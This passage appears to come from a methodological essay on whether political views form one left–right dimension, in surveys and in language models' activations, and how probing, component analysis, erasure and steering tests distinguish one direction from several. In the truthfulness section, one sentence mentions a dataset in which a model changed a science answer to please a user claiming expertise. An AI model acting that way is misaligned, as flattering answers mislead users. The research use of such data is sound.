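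An extra axis can fit coincidences, so Marble and Tyler fitted the model to a random nine-tenths of the answers and tested its predictions on the rest. They held out individual answers rather than whole people because the model can't place a person on an axis without some of that person's answers.

The study tested up to 25 axes on the 2012 American National Election Study, an academic survey in which 2,054 people answered 28 policy questions, and on the Senate's roll calls of 2005–07. For the public, adding axes beyond the first made predictions of the hidden answers worse. For the Senate, one axis did about as well as any larger number. The method can find more dimensions. When other researchers applied similar techniques to Netflix users' film ratings, the models could use 30 or 60 dimensions before overfitting became a problem.

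Politicians' opinions showed more constraint than the public's, meaning that their positions on different issues went together more closely. In the election study, using one axis raised the share of correct predictions for the public from about 62 to 69 per cent. In a survey that asked 54,068 people how they would vote on bills before Congress, the share rose from 63 to 71 per cent. In both cases, one axis removed only about a fifth of the errors that come from guessing the popular answer, compared with about two thirds for senators and for state legislators who answered a survey.

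Marble and Tyler tested whether this gap between politicians and the public arose because the two groups were asked different questions. On bills that both groups considered, using one axis raised the accuracy of predictions for senators from under 60 to nearly 90 per cent. For members of the public chosen to resemble senators in characteristics such as age and education, accuracy rose from 63 to 79 per cent, about halfway between the full public sample and the senators. The gap was just as clear when state legislators and ordinary people answered the same survey questions, with the legislators anonymous, so it did not depend on voting in public view. Politicians' backgrounds explain part of the gap, but most of it seems to come from being a politician.

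In a questionnaire for political candidates, a single axis removed far fewer errors than it did for other politicians, and adding a second axis improved accuracy by about two percentage points. The researchers suspect that problems with the data explain this, because question wordings varied and 79 per cent of the possible answers were missing.

Their test measures average accuracy, so it could miss an axis that matters a lot on a few questions, as civil rights did in the House of 1959–60. It also reduces graded answers to yes or no, which discards how strongly people feel. Other researchers have found a larger role for a second axis. Marble and Tyler report that Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018) attributed about a seventh of the variation in survey answers to one axis, and found that adding a second nearly doubled the share that ideology explained. The two axes together still left most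 of the variation unexplained.

### Economic and social views

When researchers use two axes, they usually choose one for economic issues, such as taxes and welfare, and one for social issues, such as abortion and gay rights. Treier and Hillygus (2009), in *The Nature of Political Ideology in the Contemporary Electorate*, placed Americans on both axes and found that ignoring combinations of left-wing views on one and right-wing views on the other can lead to wrong predictions about how people vote.

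Feldman and Johnston (2014), in *Understanding the Determinants of Political Ideology*, argued that at least two dimensions, economic and social, are needed to account for Americans' views on domestic policy. They showed that very different traits and circumstances predict people's positions on each. If economic and social conservatism were a single dimension, the same traits should predict both.

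This evidence can be reconciled with Marble and Tyler's result. Suppose that answers to five economic and five social questions have correlations of 0.3 within each group and 0.15 between the groups. The underlying economic and social positions then have a correlation of 0.5, so they are related but distinct. The main axis captures 29.5 per cent of the variation in answers, the contrast between economic and social views captures 14.5 per cent, and each remaining axis captures 7 per cent. The contrast could help explain why people hold their views or how they vote, but it might add little to the share of individual yes-or-no answers that a model predicts correctly, because most of the variation in each answer is idiosyncratic.

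Outside the United States, cultural and economic conservatism often don't go together. In *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2019) examined surveys from 99 countries and found that a positive correlation was uncommon. More often the correlation was negative, and people with traditional cultural views tended to want more government protection from economic risk. They describe this as a contrast between protection and freedom. In a country with this pattern, the single axis that best summarises public opinion would have cultural traditionalists who favour a generous welfare state at one end and cultural liberals who favour free markets at the other. An American left–right score would place both groups near the middle.

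In a more recent American survey, too, opinions on some issues did not line up closely with the liberal–conservative axis. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* surveyed 7,434 people, each of whom gave their position on four issues drawn at random from a list of 20. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which people differ most, then the axis at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The main axis ran from liberal to conservative. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty lay closer to the second axis, which accounted for almost as much variation. Yet when the researchers coded every answer as liberal or conservative, all pairs of issues were positively correlated. Both results would be expected if opinions shared a left–right component but also varied widely for reasons specific to particular issues.

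The two axes are nearly equal, but this is weak evidence for a strong second dimension because only about 235 people answered any given pair of issues. The paper also does not explain how the analysis treated the 16 issues that each person left blank. If it replaced each blank with the average answer, every correlation would shrink to about 16 per cent of its true size. For example, if all 20 issues really had correlations of 0.4 with one another, the main axis would account for 43 per cent of the variation in complete data and the next axis for 3 per cent. With the blanks filled in this way, the figures would be 11 and 5 per cent. The sampling, however, probably strengthened the liberal–conservative axis, since the researchers recruited 45 per cent conservatives, 40 per cent liberals and only 15 per cent moderates.

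The same survey found that a majority of participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers to the four questions they were asked. This is not strong evidence that opinions on different issues are independent, because people whose opinions are moderately correlated would also give mixed answers. If underlying opinions followed bell-shaped distributions, had correlations of 0.5 between issues and split evenly on every issue, 60 per cent of people would give mixed answers.

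### Whose opinions have become more consistent?

Americans' opinions on different issues have become more closely correlated since Converse wrote, though only slowly at first. In *Partisans without Constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) found that correlations between pairs of issues rose by only about 0.02 per decade in election surveys from 1972 to 2004, while correlations between issues and party or ideological labels rose more than twice as fast. Correlations with party can rise without voters changing their minds about policy. If an anti-abortion Democrat who likes welfare spending becomes a Republican because of abortion, her switch strengthens the correlation between abortion views and party but doesn't change the one between abortion and welfare views. Baldassarri and Gelman concluded that the parties had become better at sorting voters, not that voters had become much more ideological.

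Kozlowski and Murphy (2021), in *Issue Alignment and Partisanship in the American Public*, extended the analysis to more recent elections and found that the slow trend ended after 2004, when issue positions became more closely aligned. Stray and his co-authors cite this work in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* as a reason to expect the positive correlations in their own data. A language model trained on recent American text may therefore have learned from more closely aligned positions than one trained on text from the 1970s would have.

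Constraint also varies across the public. Marble and Tyler found more of it among people who were older, richer, better educated or more engaged in politics, and among those who knew that the Democratic Party is to the left of the Republican Party. Conservatives and Republicans showed more constraint than liberals and Democrats, and came closest to the level found among politicians. Among people who placed themselves clearly on the left or right, using one axis raised the accuracy of predictions from 60 to 73 per cent, nearly twice the gain for the public as a whole.

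People whose opinions on different issues go together most closely are also the most likely to be heard. Converse sorted voters by how well they understood political ideas. He estimated that the most sophisticated 6 per cent of the electorate would make up more than 15 per cent of the audience at a typical political rally, and the least sophisticated 21 per cent would make up only 1 per cent. People who write about politics are probably also more sophisticated than average. If so, a language model learns which opinions go together mainly from people who already know, and issues may be more closely linked in its training text than in most people's opinions.

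## Which tests can tell one direction from several?

If opinions on different issues go together in a model's training text, the model could represent all of them along one direction, or it could keep a direction for each issue and learn which positions tend to occur together. Both arrangements can produce much the same output, so researchers have to examine the activations. They can train a probe on one issue and test it on another, measure the angles between the issues' directions, count how many directions it takes to account for all the issues, or steer the model on one issue and see whether its answers on others change. These tests work best when the issues either all share one direction or have entirely separate ones. If the model combines a shared direction with issue-specific ones, the result can look like a single axis on one test and like separate directions on another.

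### Transfer and angles

In a cross-issue transfer table, each row shows the issue a probe was trained on, and each column shows the issue it was tested on. For example, the entry in the tax row and the abortion column is the accuracy of a tax probe on texts about abortion. The diagonal entries give each probe's accuracy on new texts about its own issue. If the model has a single political direction, the other entries should be about as high as the diagonal ones. They should be close to 50 per cent if each issue has its own direction.

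For the shared-plus-specific structure, write each issue's direction as

*v* = *a* × *g* + *b* × *s*

where *g* is the left–right component common to all issues and *s* is the issue's own component. These components all have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, and *a*² + *b*² = 1, so *v* also has length 1. If *a* is 0.7, the tax and abortion directions have a cosine of 0.49, as in the earlier example, and the angle between them is about 61 degrees.

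If the activations have normally distributed noise of equal size in every direction, the cosine between the tax and abortion directions determines how well a tax probe does on abortion. Suppose the two sides of the abortion debate have means *d* standard deviations apart along the abortion direction. A cut-off midway between the means classifies a share Φ(*d*/2) of the texts correctly, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution below the point *x* standard deviations above its mean. An accuracy of 93 per cent requires *d*/2 to be 1.48. With a cosine of 0.49, the two sides are 0.49 times as far apart along the tax direction, so *d*/2 falls to 0.72 and accuracy to 77 per cent.

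A tax probe loses much less accuracy on abortion texts when those texts are easy to classify. If an abortion probe classifies 99.9 per cent of them correctly, *d*/2 is 3.09. Along the tax direction *d*/2 is 1.51, so a tax probe could still classify 93 per cent correctly even though the two directions are 61 degrees apart.

The table compares this case with the two extremes. Its last three rows anticipate the tests described further on.

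| Prediction | Separate directions (*a* = 0) | Shared plus specific (*a* = 0.7) | One direction (*a* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between tax and abortion | 0 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Tax probe's accuracy on abortion, if an abortion probe gets 93% | 50% | 77% | 93% |
| The same, if an abortion probe gets 99.9% | 50% | 93% | 99.9% |
| Share of the main component among four issue directions | 25% | 62% | 100% |
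| New abortion probe's accuracy after removal of the tax direction, starting from 93% | 93% | 90% | 50% |
| Effect of tax steering on abortion, relative to its effect on tax | 0 | 0.49 | 1 |

A transfer score, the accuracy of a probe trained on one issue and tested on another, is hard to interpret without the score of a probe trained on the test issue itself. An accuracy of 93 per cent on abortion is perfect transfer if a probe trained on abortion also gets 93 per cent, but if that probe gets 99.9 per cent, the transferred probe is much worse. Texts that a probe sometimes gets wrong are better test material than strident opinion columns, which both probes may classify almost perfectly even if their directions differ.

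Training on several issues brings the probe closer to the shared component. In the worked case with 93 per cent accuracy within each issue, a probe trained on one other issue gets 77 per cent on abortion, and a probe trained on three others gets 81 per cent. Adding more issues cannot raise this above 85 per cent, because *g* has a cosine of only 0.7 with the abortion direction. The test issue has to stay out of the training set, because a probe can score well on the issues it was trained on even if they share no direction. If four issues had entirely separate directions and each issue's own probe got 99.9 per cent, a probe trained on all four could add the directions together and get 94 per cent on each issue.

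An AUC far below 0.5 also means something different from one near 0.5. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was close to 0, so the probes ranked false sentences above true ones almost every time. The probes had picked up a signal that was informative about both kinds of sentence, but its relation to truth reversed when "not" appeared. A tax probe could fail in the same way on abortion if it mainly detected support for government action, which in the United States is usually the left-wing position on taxes and the right-wing position on banning abortion.

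### When a trained probe beats the difference of averages

Measuring the angle between two issues requires a direction for each, and a trained probe can give quite a different direction from the difference of averages. In Tam's data, the trained probe's AUC was 0.23 higher than that of the difference of averages. Noise can produce a gap of that size even if the model has only one political direction.

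Suppose activations have only two entries, and the average of each entry is 1 higher in right-wing texts than in left-wing ones. The difference between the averages, Δμ, is (1, 1). Within each side, the first entry has a variance of 9, perhaps because it also reflects a text's length, and the second has a variance of 0.25. For bell-shaped scores,

AUC = Φ(*d* ÷ √2)

where *d* is again the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Along the direction (1, 1), the averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation is √9.25, or 3.04. That makes *d* 0.66 and the AUC 0.68.

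The direction (1, 1) gives the noisy entry as much weight as the reliable one. If both sides have the same covariance Σ, the table of the entries' variances and covariances, the best direction is

*w* = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) use this formula, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. When the entries vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that entry's variance, so the weights here are 1/9 and 4. With these weights, *d* is 2.03 and the AUC is 0.92. The AUC gain of 0.24 is about the same as Tam's, although here the two sides differ by one shift and one direction captures all the information about which side a text is on.

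*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes the same mechanism in probes for true and false statements. If a second feature overlaps with truth and varies within the data, training tilts the probe away from the truth direction, which reduces that feature's effect on the probe. Marks and Tegmark found that directions computed from differences of averages classified statements about as accurately as trained probes and had more influence on the models' outputs.

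Noise can also make two issues look unrelated. Suppose politics shifts activations by (1, 1) on both tax and immigration, but the first entry is noisy for tax and the second is noisy for immigration. The best weights are then (1/9, 4) for tax and (4, 1/9) for immigration. Their cosine is only 0.06, and the tax probe's AUC falls from 0.92 on tax to 0.60 on immigration. The differences of averages would have a cosine of 1, but a researcher who looked only at the trained probes would report separate directions.

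Ying and his co-authors recommend a cosine that takes the variation in the test texts into account. For probes *u* and *w* and test covariance Σ, it is

*u*ᵀΣ*w* ÷ √(*u*ᵀΣ*u* × *w*ᵀΣ*w*)

The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. In tests on Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model of 7 billion, it accounted for at least 93 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred. The ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 6 per cent in one set of tasks. The weighted cosine works less well for differences of averages, and it needs labelled texts from the issue being tested. It also measures nearly the same thing as the transfer table, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

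### Counting components

Researchers can also run principal component analysis on the directions for many issues to see how few axes would describe them. In the worked case with four issues, the main component accounts for 62 per cent and each of the other three for 13 per cent. If the directions were entirely separate, each component would account for 25 per cent.

Many programs subtract the average of the directions before computing components, which can reverse this result. In the worked case, that average contains all of the shared part, so subtracting it removes the left–right axis and leaves three equal components.

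Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, applied component analysis to the directions of 32 scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. If the scales had been at right angles, any three components would have accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation. The first three accounted for more than 45 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B and more than 33 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B. When they instead analysed the positions of 360 words on the scales, the figure rose above 70 per cent. These positions depend on the choice of words as well as on the angles between scales. Likewise, a component analysis of politicians' texts depends on the choice of texts, and could produce one large component just because the politicians belong to two parties.

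Another way to count dimensions is to train a probe, remove its direction from the activations, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probes do no better than chance. The number of rounds depends on how the researcher removes each direction, so it may not equal the number of dimensions. In the two-entry example, removing the best direction, (1/9, 4), leaves a difference between the sides that lets a new probe reach an AUC of 0.59, which suggests a second dimension. Removing (1, 1) instead leaves no difference between the averages, and a new probe gets 0.50.

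The second result would be the same however many dimensions the model used. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for erasing concepts from activations, proves that linear classifiers cannot beat a constant guess if and only if the classes have the same average activation. For a label with two values, removing the difference between the averages therefore always prevents a retrained linear probe from beating a constant guess.

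The erasure count can also change when a researcher rewrites the activations in different coordinates. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial concept that depends on a single quantity. When they mixed the coordinates reversibly, so that no information was lost, the exact count rose from one to two. In simulations with large samples, the procedure stopped after one removal in all 20 runs without mixing, but made at least two removals in all 20 runs at each of five mixing strengths.

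Removal is more useful when one issue's direction is removed and a different issue is tested. If tax and abortion share a single direction, a newly trained abortion probe should do no better than chance once the tax direction is removed. If their directions are separate, the removal should make no difference. But the test is poor at detecting partial overlap. In the worked case, the new abortion probe can still use the 87 per cent of abortion's direction that lies at right angles to tax, so its accuracy falls only from 93 to 90 per cent. A small drop therefore rules out a single axis, but the two issues may still have a substantial component in common.

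### Steering one issue and measuring another

In a spillover test, researchers add the tax direction to the activations while the model answers questions about abortion, then compare the change in its answers with the change the same steering causes on tax questions. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that steering along one semantic scale changed a model's ratings on other scales roughly in proportion to their cosines. Similarly, in the worked case, tax steering should move the model 0.49 times as far along the abortion direction as along the tax direction. The answers need not change by the same ratio, because later layers may respond more strongly on one issue than on the other.

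Spillover does not prove that the two directions share a component. Someone who knows that a stranger wants higher taxes on the rich can guess the stranger's view of abortion without confusing the two subjects. A model with entirely separate directions could likewise infer one position from the other in its later layers.

Researchers can look for this kind of inference by measuring movement along the abortion direction at each layer. At the layer where they add the tax direction, any such movement comes only from the overlap between the two directions. Movement that first appears several layers later suggests inference. Researchers can also estimate the shared component from other issues, subtract it from the tax direction, and steer with the remainder. If the effect on abortion disappears, the shared component was probably responsible.

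Finding no spillover is informative only if the steering clearly changed the model's answers about tax. Steering that is too strong can create the appearance of spillover by damaging the text so badly that answers on every subject drift towards an even split. On any issue where the model began on the left, that drift would look like a rightward shift. Steering both left and right helps distinguish a political effect from general damage, since only the political effect should reverse. Steering with random directions of the same size also helps.

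### The same tests applied to truth

The question of whether models have one truth direction or several closely parallels the one about politics, and researchers have studied it for longer. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) applied versions of all four tests in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using Llama 3.3 70B for most experiments. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. They added cases in which the model changed its answer to a science question to please a user who claimed expertise. In another set, the prompt asked for dishonest statements, so a true statement went against what the user expected.

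Probes tested on the same domain they were trained on had an AUC above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five ordinary kinds of statement transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on answers changed to please the user and on the dishonesty prompts. A probe trained on the dishonesty prompts scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds. But a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one.

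Ying and colleagues conclude that a shared direction can exist even when probes fail to transfer between domains, and domain-specific directions even when probes transfer well. The joint probe is weaker evidence for a shared direction than it first appears, because it was trained on examples from every domain and could have added several separate directions together. The removal experiment is better evidence for domain-specific directions. After the researchers removed the directions shared by all or some of the domains, newly trained probes still did well on their own domain but were close to chance on the others.

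The steering experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 factual questions, and measured how much more probability the model assigned to the right answer than to a wrong one. On a logarithmic scale, domain-specific directions increased this gap by 0.05 on average, whereas the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The effects are small, and factual questions favour directions extracted from factual statements. Still, the experiment shows that a direction that detects a property well in every domain can be poor at controlling it.

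Other researchers have reached opposite conclusions from intermediate results. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports about 70 per cent accuracy on task types absent from the training data and treats this as a sign of a universal direction. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven question sets, ranging from trivia to arithmetic, to predict whether a model's answers were right. Most pairs of probes from Qwen 2.5 7B had cosines below 0.5, and many transferred poorly between question sets.

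Azizian and colleagues call cosines below 0.5 nearly orthogonal, but that threshold is too loose. Random directions would have cosines much closer to zero, and the directions in the worked case share a large component even though their cosine is 0.49. Their better evidence for separate directions is that probes trained on six of the question sets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself.

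The number of dimensions can also change from layer to layer. An earlier study found that truth occupied two dimensions, one that held for all statements and one that reversed with negation. Poulis and colleagues traced both through Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which the earlier study had examined, each accounted for about a third. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated, so the two-dimensional structure seems to be a temporary stage in the model's processing.

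The number of directions may also depend on model size. Marks and Tegmark compared statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" with statements of the form "*x* is smaller than *y*". They found that the direction from false to true was opposite for the two forms in Llama 2 13B but shared in Llama 2 70B. Most studies of political directions use models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models might represent politics in a more unified way.

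### What a fair test needs

Two estimates of the same direction will differ by chance, so researchers need to know how high a cosine they could expect before they call one low. They can estimate this by splitting the texts on each issue in half at random and comparing the directions from the two halves. Suppose the cosine between halves is 0.8 for tax and 0.7 for abortion. Even if tax and abortion had exactly the same direction, the expected cosine between estimates from half-samples of each would be only √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. An observed cosine of 0.37 would then imply a true one of about 0.49.

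This correction can be large. If the noise were equal in 4,096 directions, with the separation from the worked case and 500 texts on each side, two estimates of the same difference of averages would have a cosine of about 0.35. The problem is usually less severe because real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, fewer than 100 in the data that Ying and colleagues used to study truth. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that mark unanswerable questions in six open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. They found angles of 14 to 29 degrees between directions estimated from halves of the same dataset, or cosines of about 0.97 to 0.87.

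The chance baseline for AUC can be higher than 0.5 when researchers select the best-performing layer. To measure it, they shuffle the labels and repeat the whole analysis, including any search for the best layer. In Kamiński and colleagues' study, shuffled labels gave AUCs of 0.47 to 0.52. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which selected the layer with the strongest result in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, reported an average of 0.588 with shuffled labels and more than 0.66 in one run out of twenty. After a similar search, an AUC of 0.62 would be weak evidence that a political probe transfers.

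Political leaning is also harder to detect in texts on some issues than on others. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests comparing each score with a floor, the score achievable from simple inputs, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. Garg probed a small model trained to combine the results of scientific studies. On noisier data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered about four fifths of the range between floor and ceiling both times. If a tax probe does worse on foreign policy than on abortion, the foreign-policy texts may contain less evidence of their writers' politics.

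Differences in wording can make one direction look like several. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) notes that low cosines between directions from different datasets could come from different kinds of error or just from different prompts, formats and labelling rules. Kamiński and colleagues tested such a case by asking whether models represent questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics, separately from maths problems with a missing number. Probes for the first kind of question were almost perfect on their own dataset and close to chance on one set of maths problems.

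However, the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources, and a classifier using only word frequencies could separate them with an AUC of 0.94. After the researchers removed what word frequencies could predict from the activations, transfer to the maths problems rose from 0.51–0.55 to 0.77–0.80 in three of the six models. Judged by angle, the direction for unanswerable questions at first looked distinct in all six models, but the difference vanished or reversed after the researchers rescaled the activations to vary equally in every direction. They had fixed their decision rules before each analysis but left the question unresolved.

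Wording can also create false transfer. If texts about tax and abortion both mention Democrats and Republicans, a probe trained on the tax texts may classify the abortion texts correctly from the party names. The best way to prevent this is to build the statements for every issue from the same templates, with no party names and with "should" and "should not" equally common on both sides. Researchers can then check whether a classifier based on word frequencies transfers between issues as well as the probe does.

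Activations also differ by subject, often more than by politics. Azizian and colleagues found that activations clustered clearly by task, while the difference between right and wrong answers was secondary. Centring by issue removes such differences by subtracting each issue's average activation from the activations of its texts, as Marks and Tegmark did for their datasets. In the worked case with 77 per cent transfer, if all the abortion texts lay two standard deviations further along the tax probe's scale than the tax texts, accuracy would fall to 55 per cent. The probe would still rank the abortion texts just as well, but the cut-off would be in the wrong place. Centring requires equal numbers of liberal and conservative texts on each issue. If 80 per cent of the immigration texts were conservative, their average would shift towards the conservative side, and centring would place liberal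 and conservative texts unevenly around the cut-off.

The labels should not determine in advance how many directions a test can find. A single DW-NOMINATE score per politician limits the test to one. Hu and colleagues go to the other extreme by using four issue areas. They define left and right within each area in advance and assume that the areas do not overlap in the model's representations. Their method can measure the angles between the four directions, but it cannot show whether an area needs two directions or whether immigration, which they group with foreign policy, belongs with social issues.

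A more neutral design would label each statement only with its position on a specific question, such as whether to raise income tax. Researchers would then use the data to determine which questions are related and which answers count as left-wing. Few members of today's Congress favour both higher taxes and a ban on abortion, so researchers would have to find texts that combine such views elsewhere or write them.

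## What is the evidence for a single liberal–conservative direction?

The main evidence for a single liberal–conservative direction comes from linear probes trained on language models' activations. In three models of about 7 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues used probes to rank US lawmakers from liberal to conservative, and they made the models' writing more liberal or more conservative by steering along the probes' directions. Tam found a similar direction in Llama 3.1 8B by training a probe on tweets. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a direction that only distinguished Democrats from Republicans would produce much the same results.

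### Ranking lawmakers from their names

Kim and colleagues wrote a prompt for each of 552 politicians in the Congress of 2019–21, a figure that includes non-voting delegates, mid-term replacements and the president. The prompt asked for a statement by the named person, "a politician in the United States", and supplied the reply's opening words, which stated that the person had said something in 2019. The researchers recorded the activations after those words, before the model wrote anything. The prompt didn't mention party or policy, so a probe could only use what the model associated with the name.

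The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, in versions tuned for conversation or for following instructions. Vicuna is a tuned version of Llama 2, so the three are not fully independent. Each model has 1,024 attention heads, and the researchers fitted a separate probe to each head using ridge regression, which penalises large weights to limit overfitting. They trained each probe on half of the lawmakers and used it to predict the DW-NOMINATE scores of the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

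Many heads in the middle layers reached rank correlations of about 0.8. The best head reached 0.854 in Llama 2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. When the researchers shuffled the scores among lawmakers, the best head reached only about 0.15, so searching through 1,024 heads cannot explain the high correlations. They also found a similar pattern in Google's smaller Gemma 2 2B.

Nonlinear probes did no better overall than linear ones, with best scores of 0.855, 0.838 and 0.872. Kim and colleagues take this as support for a linear representation. The test isn't very demanding, because a flexible probe is unlikely to learn a complicated pattern from 276 lawmakers. The result also doesn't show how many dimensions a model uses, since it could represent four separate issues linearly.

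The study found many directions, one in each head's own space, so different heads might track different issues. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised the correlations only slightly, to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885. If the heads' errors had been independent, the correlations would have exceeded 0.99. The predictions from different heads therefore seem to have similar errors for the same lawmakers. That suggests a common source of information, though every probe was trained to predict the same score and would not have picked up anything unrelated to it.

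### How far could party alone go?

Party membership could be that common source. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) maps legislators by their votes on 1,221 measures in the Congresses since 2007 and reports that Democrats and Republicans are nearly separable on the first axis. A probe that detected only party would then place almost every Democrat to the left of almost every Republican.

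To see how high such a probe would score, suppose the parties are equal in size and do not overlap, and lawmakers' true ranks run evenly from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The ranks then have a variance of 1/12. Democrats average 1/4 and Republicans average 3/4, each 1/4 from the middle, so the difference between the parties contributes (1/4)² = 1/16 to the variance. That is three quarters of the total, and differences within the parties make up the rest.

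If the probe gives every Democrat one score and every Republican another, it accounts for three quarters of the variance in the true ranks. The correlation is the square root of that share:

√(3/4) = 0.87

A real probe gives each lawmaker a slightly different score. Suppose these differences within each party are pure noise. The predicted ranks then also fill the range from 0 to 1, with a variance of 1/12, but all they have in common with the true ranks is the 1/16 that comes from party. The correlation falls to

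(1/16) ÷ (1/12) = 0.75

If the probe does order members within each party to some extent, with a rank correlation of *r*, the overall correlation is

*ρ* = 0.75 + 0.25 × *r*

The sizes of the parties need not match exactly. A split of 55 to 45 lowers the 0.75 only to 0.74.

By this calculation, the best heads did slightly worse than a bare party label but better than party plus noise. A score of 0.85 implies a correlation of about 0.4 within the parties. The true correlation would be higher if the probes put some members in the wrong party, because they would then have had to rank members within each party more accurately to reach the same score. Kim and colleagues report no within-party correlations in the paper or its appendices, so the figure can only be estimated.

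Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with two newer models. As a control, Nourji also prompted the models to reverse the letters of the lawmaker's name, a task with no political content.

| Model | Study | Best head | Implied correlation within parties | Best head, name-reversal task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Kim and colleagues | 0.854 | 0.42 | 0.771 (from Nourji) |
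| Mistral 7B | Kim and colleagues | 0.846 | 0.38 | not tested |
| Vicuna 7B | Kim and colleagues | 0.861 | 0.44 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nourji | 0.881 | 0.52 | 0.682 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Nourji | 0.833 | 0.33 | 0.692 |

The name-reversal scores are close to the 0.75 expected from party plus noise. A lawmaker's name alone seems to bring roughly party-level information into the activations, even when the task doesn't use it. Asking for a political statement adds something more. Names also carried party information in BERT, an older and much smaller language model. *C-QUERI* (2025), a study of questions asked in congressional hearings, trained BERT to predict the questioner's party, and its accuracy jumped to 92 per cent when the text included speakers' names.

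Kim and colleagues also report that the best probes explained 82 or 83 per cent of the variation in the scores themselves. Party alone could explain at least as much. If the parties' averages were −0.45 and +0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each party (round numbers roughly like those of recent Congresses), party would account for 90 per cent. When the researchers cubed the scores as a check, the probes explained between 60 and 63 per cent. Party's share in the example would also fall, to 55 per cent, because cubing stretches the differences within parties relative to the gap between them.

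Some of the apparent weakness within parties may come from the labels. Ilhan Omar, a Democrat known for her left-wing views, has sometimes voted against her party from the left, and DW-NOMINATE places her nearer the centre than her reputation suggests. A model that represented her as very liberal would score worse against DW-NOMINATE as a result. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) found something similar when it compared a model's written judgements of Swiss members of parliament with their voting records. The overall correlation was 0.963, but the model placed Green members further left than their votes did and captured differences among the Social Democrats less well than differences within other parties.

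Nourji calls for analyses that control for party. A party-by-party analysis of the American data would be simple, since Kim and colleagues have published their data and code. Nourji also points out that larger models remain untested. These probing results cover models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the most widely used ones.

### From lawmakers to news outlets and photographs

A probe might succeed with lawmakers because the model had memorised their vote scores. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to 400 American news outlets. The prompts now asked for a statement from a named outlet. They compared the probes' outputs with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which has politically balanced groups of analysts rate individual articles. The rank correlations were 0.798 for Llama 2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna.

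News outlets have no voting records, so the probes must have found something more general than memorised scores. It could still be partisan association, such as the link between Fox News and Republicans. As with parties, a probe that put every outlet in the correct half of the list but ordered each half at random would score 0.75, because the score depends only on ranks. However, many outlets are near the middle, where two-way sorting would often make mistakes, so the probes probably captured some gradation too.

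*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) extended the test to pictures using Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both images and text. Zhang trained probes on text prompts naming lawmakers, then applied them to the model's activations for 550 official portraits. The average reading for each portrait correlated at 0.54 with the lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score. For 1,367 images that members of Congress posted on Twitter, averaged by member, the correlation was 0.58.

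The model may have recognised some of the faces. It could also have used appearance, because women and members of ethnic minorities make up a larger share of congressional Democrats than of Republicans. Zhang concedes that the design cannot fully separate ideology from party or from recognition of particular politicians, but argues that this supports the case for a single direction. The direction works on names, statements and pictures, and steering along it changes how models judge bias in other people's statements, though it works less well on simulated votes. Zhang thinks this breadth suggests that models have combined identity, party and ideology into one dimension.

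That is a reasonable reading of the transfer results, but they support only a direction for partisanship. Someone can know which side a politician, a newspaper or a rural landscape is associated with without placing opinions on tax and abortion on the same scale. Zhang suggests training probes on party manifestos instead of politicians' names, which would at least make the probes less dependent on the model recognizing politicians.

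### Steering on nine issues

Kim and colleagues next used the probes' directions to steer the models as they wrote short statements on nine issues: immigration, guns, abortion, climate change, free speech, gay marriage, LGBTQ+ rights, trust in science, and social media regulation. They varied the steering strength from −30 (liberal) to +30 (conservative) and the number of steered attention heads from 16 to 96, producing 1,134 statements. GPT-4o rated each statement on a seven-point scale from conservative to liberal. On a sample of 21 statements, its ratings agreed closely with the average ratings of ten people chosen for political balance.

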